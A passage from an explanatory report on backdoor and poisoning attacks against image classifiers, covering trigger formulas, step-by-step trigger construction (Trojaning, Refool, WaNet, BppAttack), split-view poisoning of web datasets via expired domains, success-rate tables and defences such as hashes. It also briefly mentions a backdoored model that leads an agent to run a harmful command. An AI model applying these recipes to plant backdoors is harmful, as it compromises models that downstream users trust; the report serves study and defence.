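| Backdoored, k = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| Backdoored, k = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Without strengthening (k = 1), the backdoor still had a weak effect. The backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the honest network on clean signs, so a user would have had no reason to reject it. On triggered signs, it was 8.6 percentage points less accurate than the honest network but still classified most of them correctly.

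The effect also varied by class. For mandatory signs, the trigger reduced the backdoored network's accuracy from 69.0% to 46.7%, compared with a fall from 55.3% to 50.5% in the honest network. For warning signs, even the honest network fell from 68.1% to 50.8%, so the sticker alone caused much of the damage there.

The neurons that responded to the trigger were in the last convolutional layer, which the user didn't retrain, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that these neurons still responded to it in the Swedish network. This may also explain why the trigger caused confusion rather than one particular wrong answer. If these neurons are almost inactive on clean images, clean training barely adjusts the new weights that connect them to the next layer. Those weights stay close to their random starting values, so the trigger pushes the class scores in more or less arbitrary directions. Gu and colleagues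 didn't test this explanation.

Strengthening the neurons made the attack much more damaging. At k = 20, accuracy on triggered signs was about 25 points below that of the honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but in their measurements it was 4.4 points below the honestly trained network's and 6.6 points below the unstrengthened backdoored network's.

A factor of 10 looks better for the attacker. It lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 points from the honest baseline and still reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 49.7%. Beyond a factor of 50, clean and triggered accuracy fell at nearly the same rate, so strengthening the backdoor further mostly made the model worse on all inputs. A user with no honest Swedish network for comparison might accept a clean accuracy of 68.3%, but would be more likely to question 59.4%.

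### Backdoors made for a task the victim hasn't started yet

An attacker who knows what the victim will do with the model can aim for more than arbitrary errors. *BadBone* (2026) plants a backdoor in a backbone, a large pretrained network that other people adapt to their own tasks. The victim adapts it by visual prompt learning, which means training a pattern to add to every input and using a label mapping to translate the backbone's original classes into the new ones. This typically leaves the backbone's weights unchanged.

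The backdoor works only if the attacker knows the victim's task and the victim follows the expected label mapping. *BadBone* defends the first assumption by saying that model providers typically help their customers choose a suitable model. That may be true of a supplier with a few business customers, but someone who uploads a model to a public repository doesn't usually talk to the people who download it. The attack also targets victims without advanced machine-learning expertise.

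When both conditions held, the trigger fooled the adapted model close to 99% of the time on standard image tests, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The attacker could use a dataset with similar content instead of the victim's own data. With one very different dataset, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless at its real task, which the victim would have noticed.

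This is a far stronger result than the drop in accuracy on Swedish signs, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the user retrains several layers without guidance from the attacker, while the *BadBone* victim keeps the backbone's weights and uses the attacker's mapping. Together, the results suggest that what the victim does after downloading a model matters about as much as how the attacker trained it.

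### Could someone poison a dataset collected from the web?

Most poisoning studies assume that the attacker's samples are already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get them there.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. The people who train on the images may download them years after the people who compiled the list saw them. In the meantime, some of the web domains expire, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

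*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The backdoor experiments in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* used 300 poisoned images in a dataset of 3 million, which is also 0.01%. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so even on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

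Poisoned addresses matter only if people still download from them. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled for that dataset, including at least one from each of the six domains. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered every request with a "not found" error, so they didn't poison any.

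This attacker is weaker in one way than the data supplier in Li and colleagues' table, because the captions are fixed. The attacker can get around this by buying domains that host images whose captions name the target class, then replacing those images with pictures of something else to create mislabelled examples.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether control of the images is enough by training a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images in their own copy. In 60% of trials, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to one particular image. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a particular image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both tests are targeted poisoning, since neither used a trigger. They show that an attacker can influence a model by changing 0.00025% of its training data, but they don't measure how well a backdoor would work.

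The route is less relevant to a company that photographs and labels its own traffic signs. But three of the ten datasets contained faces labelled with people's names, the kind of data used to train an ordinary classifier. For VGG Face, with 2.6 million images, $1,000 would have bought at least 0.17%, or about 4,400 images. Chen and colleagues needed no more than 50 poisoned samples in some of their face-recognition attacks. An attacker would still need enough of the available images to be of the person chosen as the target, and we can't tell that from the overall percentage.

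The people who compile a dataset can block split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. The download program then rejects any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers, but three large datasets published after the study first appeared did not include hashes. The check also rejects harmless images that a website has resized or re-encoded, and it can't help if an image was already poisoned when the compilers first saw it.

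Text datasets have a related weakness. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but many datasets use copies of the site that Wikipedia makes on a regular schedule. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict when a given article will be copied, and so could make a malicious edit just before then. The edit would remain in the copy even if someone removed it from the live page soon afterward.

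### Could someone get a victim to use a backdoored model?

In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models, which listed 39 of them. The list was on a wiki page, so an attacker could have added a backdoored model or changed the link for an existing one. The attacker could also have broken into a server that stored the weights.

An entry could list a hash for users to check, but 22 of the entries had none. For one well-known model, the published hash didn't match the file that users downloaded. Gu and colleagues thought the owner had probably forgotten to update it. None of the model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. This is old evidence about one repository, but it shows that a safeguard can go unused. Even a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher intended to share, so it doesn't protect users when the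 publisher is the attacker.

Reliance on other people's models has since become harder to avoid. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *BackdoorIDS* that training a vision encoder, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use, on internet-scale data costs so much that most users rely on third-party encoders, often without knowing exactly where they came from. These users rarely have the original training data, which many methods for finding backdoors require. Huang and colleagues therefore assume a victim who has only the encoder and the image to be classified. Researchers have also built backdoors that pass several published model scans, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a model is safe.

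The platform route is harder to assess. A large cloud company would risk its reputation by tampering with a customer's model, but a dishonest employee or an intruder could have the same access. Of the routes in Li and colleagues' table, web data has the most direct evidence of feasibility, because Carlini and colleagues bought domains and watched people download from them. Federated learning is easier to attack when anyone can join. The hardware attack requires a dishonest manufacturer or an insider at one.

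### Has anyone found a backdoored classifier in use?

The documented cases of real poisoning don't clearly include one. Vassilev and colleagues describe three incidents, and they don't mention a trigger in any of them:

- In 2016, Twitter users fed hostile messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down within a day.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in an attempt to corrupt its spam filter, so that later malicious emails would get through.
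- On VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, someone submitted many slightly different samples from one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify that family.

The spam filter and the malware service are both classifiers, but the attackers tried to get a whole kind of input misclassified, without adding a secret pattern. All three systems also kept learning from new data after release, so outsiders could influence them. Outsiders don't have that opportunity with a classifier trained once on a fixed dataset.

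Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used split-view poisoning, by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3 million images, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. Its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains that hosted at least one modified image and found none that looked malicious. Because they checked only a sample, they can't rule out a small attack.

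The evidence for the newer techniques comes from laboratories. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the *BadBone* attack in deployed systems, and that Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use its weight-editing technique. These statements are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a victim might easily mistake a triggered error for an ordinary one.

Reports of "malicious models" in public repositories often concern harmful code in the model file rather than a backdoor in the network's weights. Some model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as a user loads the file. An attacker can use this to steal passwords or install other software, even if the network itself has no backdoor. NIST's 2023 taxonomy lists this weakness, called a deserialization vulnerability, separately from poisoning attacks. A backdoor in the weights needs no such code,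 so a scanner that looks for harmful code could miss it. Microsoft's demonstration also counts as a backdoor in the weights, even though it ends with an agent running a harmful command, because the weights contain the hidden behaviour.

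## How are patch and blended triggers built?

The two oldest ways for an attacker to add a trigger to training images are to paste a small pattern over part of each image (a patch) and to mix a faint picture into the whole of it (a blend). *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) classes simple patterns such as a white patch as "input-space" triggers and contrasts them with "feature-space" triggers, which use complex transformations that people can hardly see.

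### The two formulas

A patch replaces some pixels and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image and x′ is the triggered image, which was written G(x) earlier. The pattern p is an image the same size as x. The mask m is a grid with a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying two grids position by position. The formula keeps the original pixels where m is 0 and replaces them with the pattern's pixels where m is 1.

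A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. The mask for a 3 × 3 patch contains nine 1s, so the patch replaces 9 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, and leaves the other 1,015 unchanged.

A blend changes every pixel a little:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αk

The key k is a picture as large as the image, and the blend ratio α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the key's brightness at the same spot is 50. With α = 0.2, the new value is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. The image is unchanged at α = 0 and completely replaced by the key at α = 1. Benchmarks call this attack Blended. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, illustrates it with a picture of Hello Kitty, one of the keys in the original experiments.

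The blend formula can be rearranged as x′ − x = α(k − x), so at α = 0.2 no pixel can change by more than 51 levels, while a patch can change a pixel by up to 255. The blend can still change the image more in total because it alters every pixel. If the patch pattern and the blend key both differ from the image by 100 levels everywhere, a 3 × 3 patch changes the image by a total of 9 × 100 = 900 levels, and the blend changes it by 1,024 × 20 = 20,480. A patch also destroys whatever it covers, whereas a blend leaves a slightly weakened copy of the whole scene.

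*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* covers both methods with one formula. In the notation used here, it is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ ((1 − α)x + αp)

Setting α to 1 gives a patch, and filling the mask with 1s gives a blend. An α below 1 with a mask that covers only part of the image gives a see-through patch. That study calls α the trigger's "transparency", although a higher α makes the trigger easier to see. Other researchers use the word in its ordinary sense, so a trigger with 70% transparency is faint. This report calls α "opacity" to avoid confusion.

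### A single photograph as the key

Chen and colleagues tested blending and several related methods in their 2017 face-recognition study. They trained a nine-layer network, DeepID, on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. Without poisoned data, its accuracy was 97.83%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 85%, which is stricter than the usual rule that the target label must score highest.

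In Chen and colleagues' simplest attack, the key is one photograph of a face. The attacker makes five copies, changes each colour value by a random amount of up to 5 levels, labels the copies as the target person and adds them to the training set. The researchers ran this experiment ten times. Every time, the network gave the target label to the photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies of it, and its clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

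Five samples are enough because the network has to recognise only one picture. The new copies look the same as the original to a person, so the experiment doesn't show that a fresh photograph of the same face would work. To let many people use the backdoor, an attacker needs a pattern that they can share.

### A shared pattern, faint in training and strong in use

For the blended attack, Chen and colleagues used two keys, the Hello Kitty cartoon and a picture of random coloured noise. They blended a key into faces that weren't in the training set, labelled the results as the target person and added between 115 and 1,154 of them to the training set. They also used different blend ratios (α) in training and at test time. The attacker wants a low α in training, so that nobody who inspects the data notices the pattern, but can often use a higher one at test time.

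The table gives attack success rates for some of these combinations.

| Key | α in training | Poisoned samples | α = 0.1 at test | α = 0.2 at test | α = 0.5 at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2% | 75.4% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 577 | 83.7% | 99.6% | – |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
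| Random noise | 0.1 | 577 | 28.0% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

A stronger pattern at test time always helped the attack. With Hello Kitty blended at an α of only 0.02 in training, 115 samples gave 83.0% success when the attacker raised α to 0.2 at test time. In the blend formula, the change to the image is proportional to α, which suggests that a network that has learned to react to a faint version of the key will react more strongly to a clearer one.

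However, training on a stronger pattern made faint test triggers less effective, because a network trained only on strong triggers can fit its training data without responding to weak ones. For the noise key, raising the training α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the success of faint triggers at every sample count. With 577 samples, success at a test α of 0.1 fell from 28.0% to 6.8%.

At α = 0.2, the Hello Kitty key looks like a watermark, while the noise key is still hard to notice. Hello Kitty therefore needs a much lower α in training to go unnoticed, but it also works at a much lower α.

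### Glasses as a trigger

A blended trigger requires the attacker to control every pixel at test time, which is impractical for someone standing in front of a camera. Chen and colleagues' second method, accessory injection, pastes pictures of glasses onto faces, so the trigger is a patch whose mask has the shape of the glasses. With a medium-sized pair, 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate of about 90%.

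The third method, blended accessory injection, blends the glasses into the training images at α = 0.2, which makes them hard to see, and uses fully opaque glasses at test time. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 samples again gave more than 90%. With black-framed reading glasses, 57 samples gave only 7.25% for the large pair, and 115 samples gave only 22.13% for the medium pair. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 samples, every pair they tried gave more than 90%.

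The figure of "about 50 poisoned samples" usually quoted from this study therefore depends on the pattern. Fifty-seven samples are less than 0.01% of the dataset's 600,000 images, but the average person in the dataset has about 470 images, so the poison would make up roughly a tenth of the images with the target's label.

Chen and colleagues then tested real glasses. They photographed five friends in both red-framed reading glasses and black sunglasses, from five angles in each pair, for 50 photographs in total. To test one person, they trained the network on the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited faces. No training image showed the test person's face.

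With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached 100% success after 40 poisoned samples, but the others stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses were harder to learn. After 80 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded on at least 20% of each person's photographs. It also worked on some photographs taken from extreme angles, where little more than the side of the glasses was visible.

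These percentages are rough because they come from so few photographs. The attack also needed both real and edited photographs in the training data, so the attacker has to photograph people wearing the glasses beforehand.

Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, a network whose first 37 layers had already been trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer. The Hello Kitty pattern needed 1,154 samples to reach 92.7%, while on DeepID it had reached 95.7% with 230 samples at the same blend ratios. The noise key was easier to learn than on DeepID, reaching 99.86% with 11 samples. If the earlier layers can't change, the attack depends on how strongly they already respond to the pattern.

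### Computing the trigger from the model

An attacker who has the model can choose a pattern that its layers already respond to. Liu, Ma and colleagues do this in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Their attacker downloads a finished model, has none of its original training data and wants to add a backdoor by retraining part of it. The trigger comes first:

1. Choose a mask, such as a square or the outline of the Apple logo, and a layer near the middle of the network.
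2. In that layer, choose a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. The attack adds up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and takes the neuron with the largest sum.
3. Fill the mask with random pixel values and set the rest of the image to zero.
4. Compute how the neuron's output would change with each pixel, and adjust the pixels inside the mask to bring the output closer to a high target value.
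5. Repeat step 4 until the output is close enough to the target or the attack reaches a fixed number of rounds.

If f(x) is the neuron's output and v is the target value, each round reduces the squared error (v − f(x))² by replacing x with x − r(m ⊙ Δ), where Δ is the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels and r is the step size. Multiplying by the mask m keeps pixels outside the mask at zero. With several neurons, the attack adds up their squared errors.

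The result is a colourful pattern in the shape of the mask. In a 38-layer face-recognition network, the pattern raised the chosen neuron's output from 0 to 107 and took about 13 minutes to compute on a laptop.

The attacker then makes a retraining image for each person the network can recognize, adjusting an average face until the network classifies it as that person with high confidence. These images usually look nothing like the person, but they can replace the original training images. The attacker adds the trigger to a copy of each one, labels the copy as the target person and retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. Retraining strengthens the path from that neuron to the target label and weakens other paths to that label, so that ordinary faces keep their correct labels.

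Liu and colleagues tested whether the choice of neuron matters. With the best-connected neuron, the attack succeeded on 91.6% of triggered faces that the network already knew, and clean accuracy was 71.7%. With a randomly chosen neuron whose output the trigger couldn't raise, the figures were 47.4% and 57.3%. In another test, a trigger computed directly from the target person's output neuron succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 100% for one computed from an inner neuron, and clean accuracy was the same for both.

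A neuron in the middle of the network works best, because one close to the input depends on only a small part of the image, and so of the trigger, while one close to the output leaves few layers to retrain.

Liu and colleagues argue that an ordinary logo excites many neurons slightly, so retraining has to enlarge many weights and damages the model's normal behaviour. This is a good reason to compute the trigger when the attacker has no original data and retrains only some layers. The argument is weaker for an attacker who poisons the original training set, since the yellow square and purple sunglasses were arbitrary patterns and both worked.

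### Does a larger trigger work better?

*SoK* is the largest controlled comparison of patch triggers among these studies, with roughly 11,000 backdoored models. It used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and four standard networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152). Each patch was a square in one of three sizes, five positions and three colours, and the poisoning rate was 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%. *SoK* trained each combination five times. All the networks started from existing weights, and for most of them training changed little more than the last layer.

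The size of the patch had a large effect on the attack success rate. One test used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with a 1% poisoning rate and a black square in the bottom-right corner as the trigger. Increasing the square's side from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate from 40% to more than 90%. In a similar test with GoogLeNet, the rate rose from about 10%, close to chance with ten classes, to more than 80%.

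*SoK* concludes that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate. The comparison is reasonably fair because the square's area and the number of poisoned samples both quadruple from the lowest setting to the highest. With the largest squares, raising the poisoning rate often made little difference.

But this finding may not carry over to networks trained from scratch, because the frozen layers can't learn to detect a tiny square. When *SoK* froze AlexNet in the same way as the other networks, the attack almost never worked, and it had to retrain more of AlexNet's layers to get useful results. Gu and colleagues, who trained the whole network but also used more poisoned data, succeeded almost every time with a single-pixel trigger covering 0.13% of the image, less than the smallest square in *SoK*.

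Liu and colleagues also varied size, along with transparency, in their face-recognition attack. Before the attack, the network's clean accuracy was about 78%.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate on faces the network knew |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of the image's area | 55.2% | 71.5% |
| 7% of the image's area | 72.0% | 98.8% |
| 10% of the image's area | 78.0% | 100.0% |
| No transparency | 72.0% | 98.8% |
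| 30% transparency | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| 50% transparency | 72.0% | 59.2% |
| 70% transparency | 71.8% | 36.2% |

The smallest trigger failed more often and lowered the network's clean accuracy by 23 percentage points. An attacker who shrinks the trigger to hide it could therefore make the model itself look suspicious.

The percentages in the two studies aren't comparable because Liu and colleagues measure the trigger's area, while *SoK* measures the length of its side. The largest trigger in *SoK* is a square with sides 8% as long as the image's, so it covers only 0.64% of the image, far less than the smallest trigger in the table.

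### Position and colour

No trigger position was best on all three datasets in *SoK*. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the four corners worked about equally well and the middle was worse, although the difference almost disappeared with the largest square. On Tiny ImageNet, the trigger worked in the middle but mostly failed in the corners. *SoK* suggests that this is because objects are usually centred in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not in Tiny ImageNet. This explanation is plausible, but *SoK* didn't test it by shifting the images.

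*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* compared a black square in a fixed place with the same square in a random place, using three networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of flower photographs. The fixed square succeeded more often in all six combinations, by 7 to 24 percentage points. For example, with ResNet-50 on the flowers, the fixed square succeeded 75% of the time and the random one 64%. This agrees with the captioned-image experiments, where a fixed patch was easier to learn from a few examples.

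The effect of a patch's colour depends on the background. A black square in the corner of an MNIST image rarely works because the corner is usually black, so the triggered image is nearly identical to the original. A white square works well there. On Tiny ImageNet, a green square was more effective than a black or white one. An attacker can predict the MNIST result by looking at the images, but would probably have to test colours to find the best one for ordinary photographs.

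### Opacity, and triggers that don't match

*SoK* did not test opacity. In tests by Liu and colleagues, fainter triggers worked less often, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The exact figures need some caution, because the paper also reports 95.5% success for a face-recognition trigger listed as 70% transparent, which is hard to reconcile with the 36.2% in the table. On faces of people the network had never learned, even the faintest trigger in the table succeeded 91.0% of the time, probably because it didn't have to outweigh strong evidence for another person.

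*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* used 432 training runs to test the effect of opacity (α) for two patterns that cover the whole image, a sine wave and a pattern derived from the dataset. Raising α often made the attack much more effective, but the attack worked best when people could easily see the pattern. According to the study, a visible trigger may still be practical in a very large dataset if nobody can check more than a small fraction of the images.

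In one test at α = 1, the success rate was 0%. At that setting the pattern replaces the whole picture, so all the triggered test images are identical and the success rate can only be 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues ran the equivalent test by giving their networks the key alone, and the networks always output the target label.

Most of these experiments use the same trigger in training and at test time. Li, Zhai and colleagues showed in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) that such attacks become less reliable when the trigger's appearance or location changes between the two. Their *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) adds that the attacks are far less effective with real objects, because a camera rarely captures the trigger with exactly the same location and appearance.

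This is consistent with the blending results, because the effect depends on how the test trigger differs from the training one. Chen and colleagues found that making the same pattern stronger at test time helped the attack, while making it fainter hurt it. Moving a patch is different because the network may have learned to detect it in only one place. The attacker can prepare for this by varying the trigger's position in the training images, but the network then needs more poisoned samples to learn the trigger.

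*Lilith* (2026) notes that a trigger can work without being an exact visual copy of the training examples, but that how far it can differ from them is still not well understood. The evidence here supports a modest rule for attackers, which is to train on a faint pattern and then use a stronger version in the same place. The evidence gives much less guidance about triggers that change in several ways at once.

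## How are triggers made hard to see or different for every image?

A patch is easy for a network to learn, but a person who looks through the training data may notice it. A reviewer who finds one stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" can then search for the others. Attackers can make the trigger fainter, so that a reviewer is less likely to notice it, or vary it from image to image, so that there is no single pattern to search for. Neither change hides a wrong label, such as "speed limit" on a stop sign.

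### Three separate properties

Papers often use words like "invisible" and "dynamic" as if they went together, but a trigger has three properties that can vary independently:

- Visibility is whether a person looking at the image would notice the trigger.
- Extent is whether the trigger changes a small area (local) or the whole image (global).
- Variation is whether the attacker uses the same trigger on every image or a different one on each (sample-specific).

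The yellow square and the blended Hello Kitty picture are both the same on every image. The square is visible and covers a small area, while the picture covers the whole image and its visibility depends on the blend ratio.

Variation is the hardest of the three to define, because an attacker can apply the same rule to every image and still change each one differently. For example, if the rule rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest ten, a pixel at 104 loses 4 levels and one at 97 gains 3, so the change, x′ − x, depends on the image.

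### Adding a wave or a reflection

SIG, one of the attacks in the BackdoorBench comparison, comes from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, by Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019). It adds a wave to the brightness of the image:

x′(i, j) = x(i, j) + Δ sin(2πjf / m)

Here i is the pixel's row, j is its column and m is the number of columns. The frequency f is the number of waves across the image, and Δ is their strength. The added amount depends only on the column, so it forms vertical light and dark stripes. With Δ = 20 and f = 6 on an image 32 pixels wide, a pixel of brightness 100 becomes about 118 in the first column and 80 in the fourth.

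SIG is a clean-label attack because the attacker doesn't change any labels. The attacker needs access only to some training images of the target class and no knowledge of the network, but must suit the signal to the data. For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a ramp that slowly brightens the dark background from left to right. For traffic-sign photographs, which have much more texture, they used the wave because the same kind of ramp was hard for a network to detect.

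In the 2019 traffic-sign tests, Barni and colleagues altered 20% of the target class's images. Depending on the target sign, the average success rate was 26% to 73% with the weakest stripes at test time and 78% to 93% with the strongest. These averages cover only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so they overstate how well the attack worked overall. SIG's main weakness is that the stripes often have to be stronger at test time than in training. Even at Δ = 20, Barni and colleagues describe them as almost, but not perfectly, invisible.

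Refool, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, hides the trigger by making it look natural. (This is a different team from the one that computed triggers from a model's neurons.) Photographs taken through glass often contain a faint reflection, and Refool adds one on purpose:

x′ = x + x_R ⊗ k

The reflected photograph is x_R, and ⊗ stands for convolution with a small filter k. The filter can fade the reflection, blur it as if it were out of focus, or produce two slightly shifted copies, as thick glass does.

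Some reflections work better than others, so the attacker selects them by trial:

1. Collect 5,000 ordinary photographs from a public dataset and choose 200 at random.
2. Add them as reflections to training images and train a trial model.
3. Score each reflection by how many validation images it sends to the target class. Give the photographs not yet tried the median score, so that some of them get a turn.
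4. Choose the 200 with the highest scores and repeat.

Liu and colleagues found effective reflections within nine rounds of selection on German traffic signs, then used the same ones to attack classifiers of faces and everyday objects. The attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's dataset to select reflections. Like SIG, Refool requires access to training images of the target class and doesn't change their labels.

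In 2020, Refool succeeded on 75% to 92% of triggered images across five datasets with 20% of the target class poisoned, compared with 52% to 73% for SIG. Its main weakness is that people can see the reflection, so the attack depends on a reviewer assuming that it got into the photo by accident. The reflections used at test time also came from the selected set, so these success rates don't show whether an ordinary reflection, such as one in a shop window, could trigger the backdoor by accident.

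### Warping the image

SIG and Refool both add something to the picture. In *WaNet* (2021), Nguyen and Tran bend the picture slightly instead, on the theory that people are good at spotting things that don't belong but bad at noticing small distortions. The attacker builds the distortion as follows:

1. Lay a grid of k × k evenly spaced control points over the image. The default, k = 4, gives 16 points.
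2. Give each point a random horizontal and vertical shift. Rescale the shifts so that their average size equals a chosen strength s, which is 0.5 by default.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points to get a shift for every pixel. This set of shifts is the warping field, M.
4. Limit the shifts near the edges so that no pixel takes its value from outside the image, which would leave a suspicious border.
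5. Resample the image. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from the shifted position in the original. If that position falls between pixels, the program computes a weighted average of the nearest ones.

The attacker generates M once and uses it on every image, but its effect depends on what is in the image. Suppose a pixel's new value comes from a point halfway between two original pixels. If both have a brightness of 100, as they might in a clear sky, the new value is also 100. If one is 100 and the other is 200, as at the edge of a sign, the new value is 150.

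A network trained only on clean and warped images reached high accuracy on both, but it had learned to recognise small pixel artefacts rather than the warp. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode" to training. They apply the warp M to 10% of the inputs and give them the target label. Another 20% get M plus random noise and keep their correct labels, and the remaining 70% are unaltered. This trains the network to respond to M but not to other warps.

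WaNet assumes the attacker fully controls training. In 2021, its attack success rate was between 98.8% and 99.9% on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 94.2% of unwarped images and 93.6% of images with a randomly altered warp. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the network still assigned the target label to 96% of the photos.

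The main weakness of warping is that a small warp can be hard for some networks to learn. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) repeated the warping attack on CIFAR-10. It succeeded 98.5% of the time on a standard convolutional network, but only 22.1% of the time on a small vision transformer, which divides the image into tiles and compares them. A plain patch succeeded 100% of the time on both.

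### Changing the numbers behind the colours

Computers usually store each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, and people can't see the difference between neighbouring levels. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes an early attack that exploits this by writing the trigger into the lowest bit of each colour value, so that a 200 might become a 201. This is a standard trick in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside another file. Larger triggers were easier for the network to learn.

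Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduce the number of levels instead. With m bits in the original and d bits in the triggered image, each colour value x becomes

T(x) = round( x / (2^m − 1) × (2^d − 1) ) / (2^d − 1) × (2^m − 1)

The default is d = 5, which leaves 32 levels. A value of 100 becomes 100 / 255 × 31 = 12.2, which rounds to 12, and 12 / 31 × 255 gives about 99. Rounding alone never moves a value by more than about 4 on the 0–255 scale, but it can produce visible bands in a smooth sky. The attack therefore uses dithering, which spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours and breaks up the bands.

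Reducing an image's colours changes it so little that ordinary training has trouble learning the trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore use contrastive training, which teaches the network to give similar internal representations to images with the same label and different ones to images with different labels. They also generate adversarial examples, whose small perturbations push an image towards the target label, and train the network to treat these as negative examples, so that it ignores other small changes and responds only to the reduced colours.

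The attacker must control the data, the training procedure and the model's code. Success rates reported in 2022 were above 99.7% on four datasets when all triggered images had the same target label. They stayed high with up to 6 bits but fell with 7, where the triggered image is almost identical to the original.

BppAttack's main weakness is that it needs a large share of poisoned data and a suitable network. On Tiny ImageNet, Tajalli and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.4% when 5% of the training set was poisoned, but only 4.7% when 0.3% was. A patch still reached 94.0% at 0.3%. On the small vision transformer, BppAttack succeeded 3.5% of the time. The trigger is also easy to find for anyone who knows to look, because a 5-bit image has at most 32 values in each colour channel. Wang and colleagues suggest colour-depth checks as a possible defence.

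### Changing frequencies

Any digital image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as the shading of a wall, and high frequencies describe fine detail. A mathematical transform converts the pixels into coefficients that give the strength of each wave. In a frequency-domain attack, the attacker changes a few of these coefficients and then uses the inverse transform to turn them back into an image. Abbasi and colleagues group frequency-domain triggers with blended ones because both spread their changes across the image.

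SIG is a simple example of a frequency attack, though its formula works directly on pixels. Adding a wave with f = 6 changes only the coefficients for that frequency. An attacker who edits the coefficients directly can choose the frequencies more carefully, for instance by placing the change where the image already has a lot of detail. The success rate depends on which frequencies the attacker changes and by how much, so the historical SIG figures are not a guide to frequency attacks in general.

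If the change to an image's frequency coefficients is fixed, the attacker can apply it to training images without controlling the training run. But a change confined to a few frequencies can stand out in a plot of the coefficients even if nobody can see it in the image. JPEG compression could also weaken the trigger, because it discards some fine detail.

### Letting a network write the trigger

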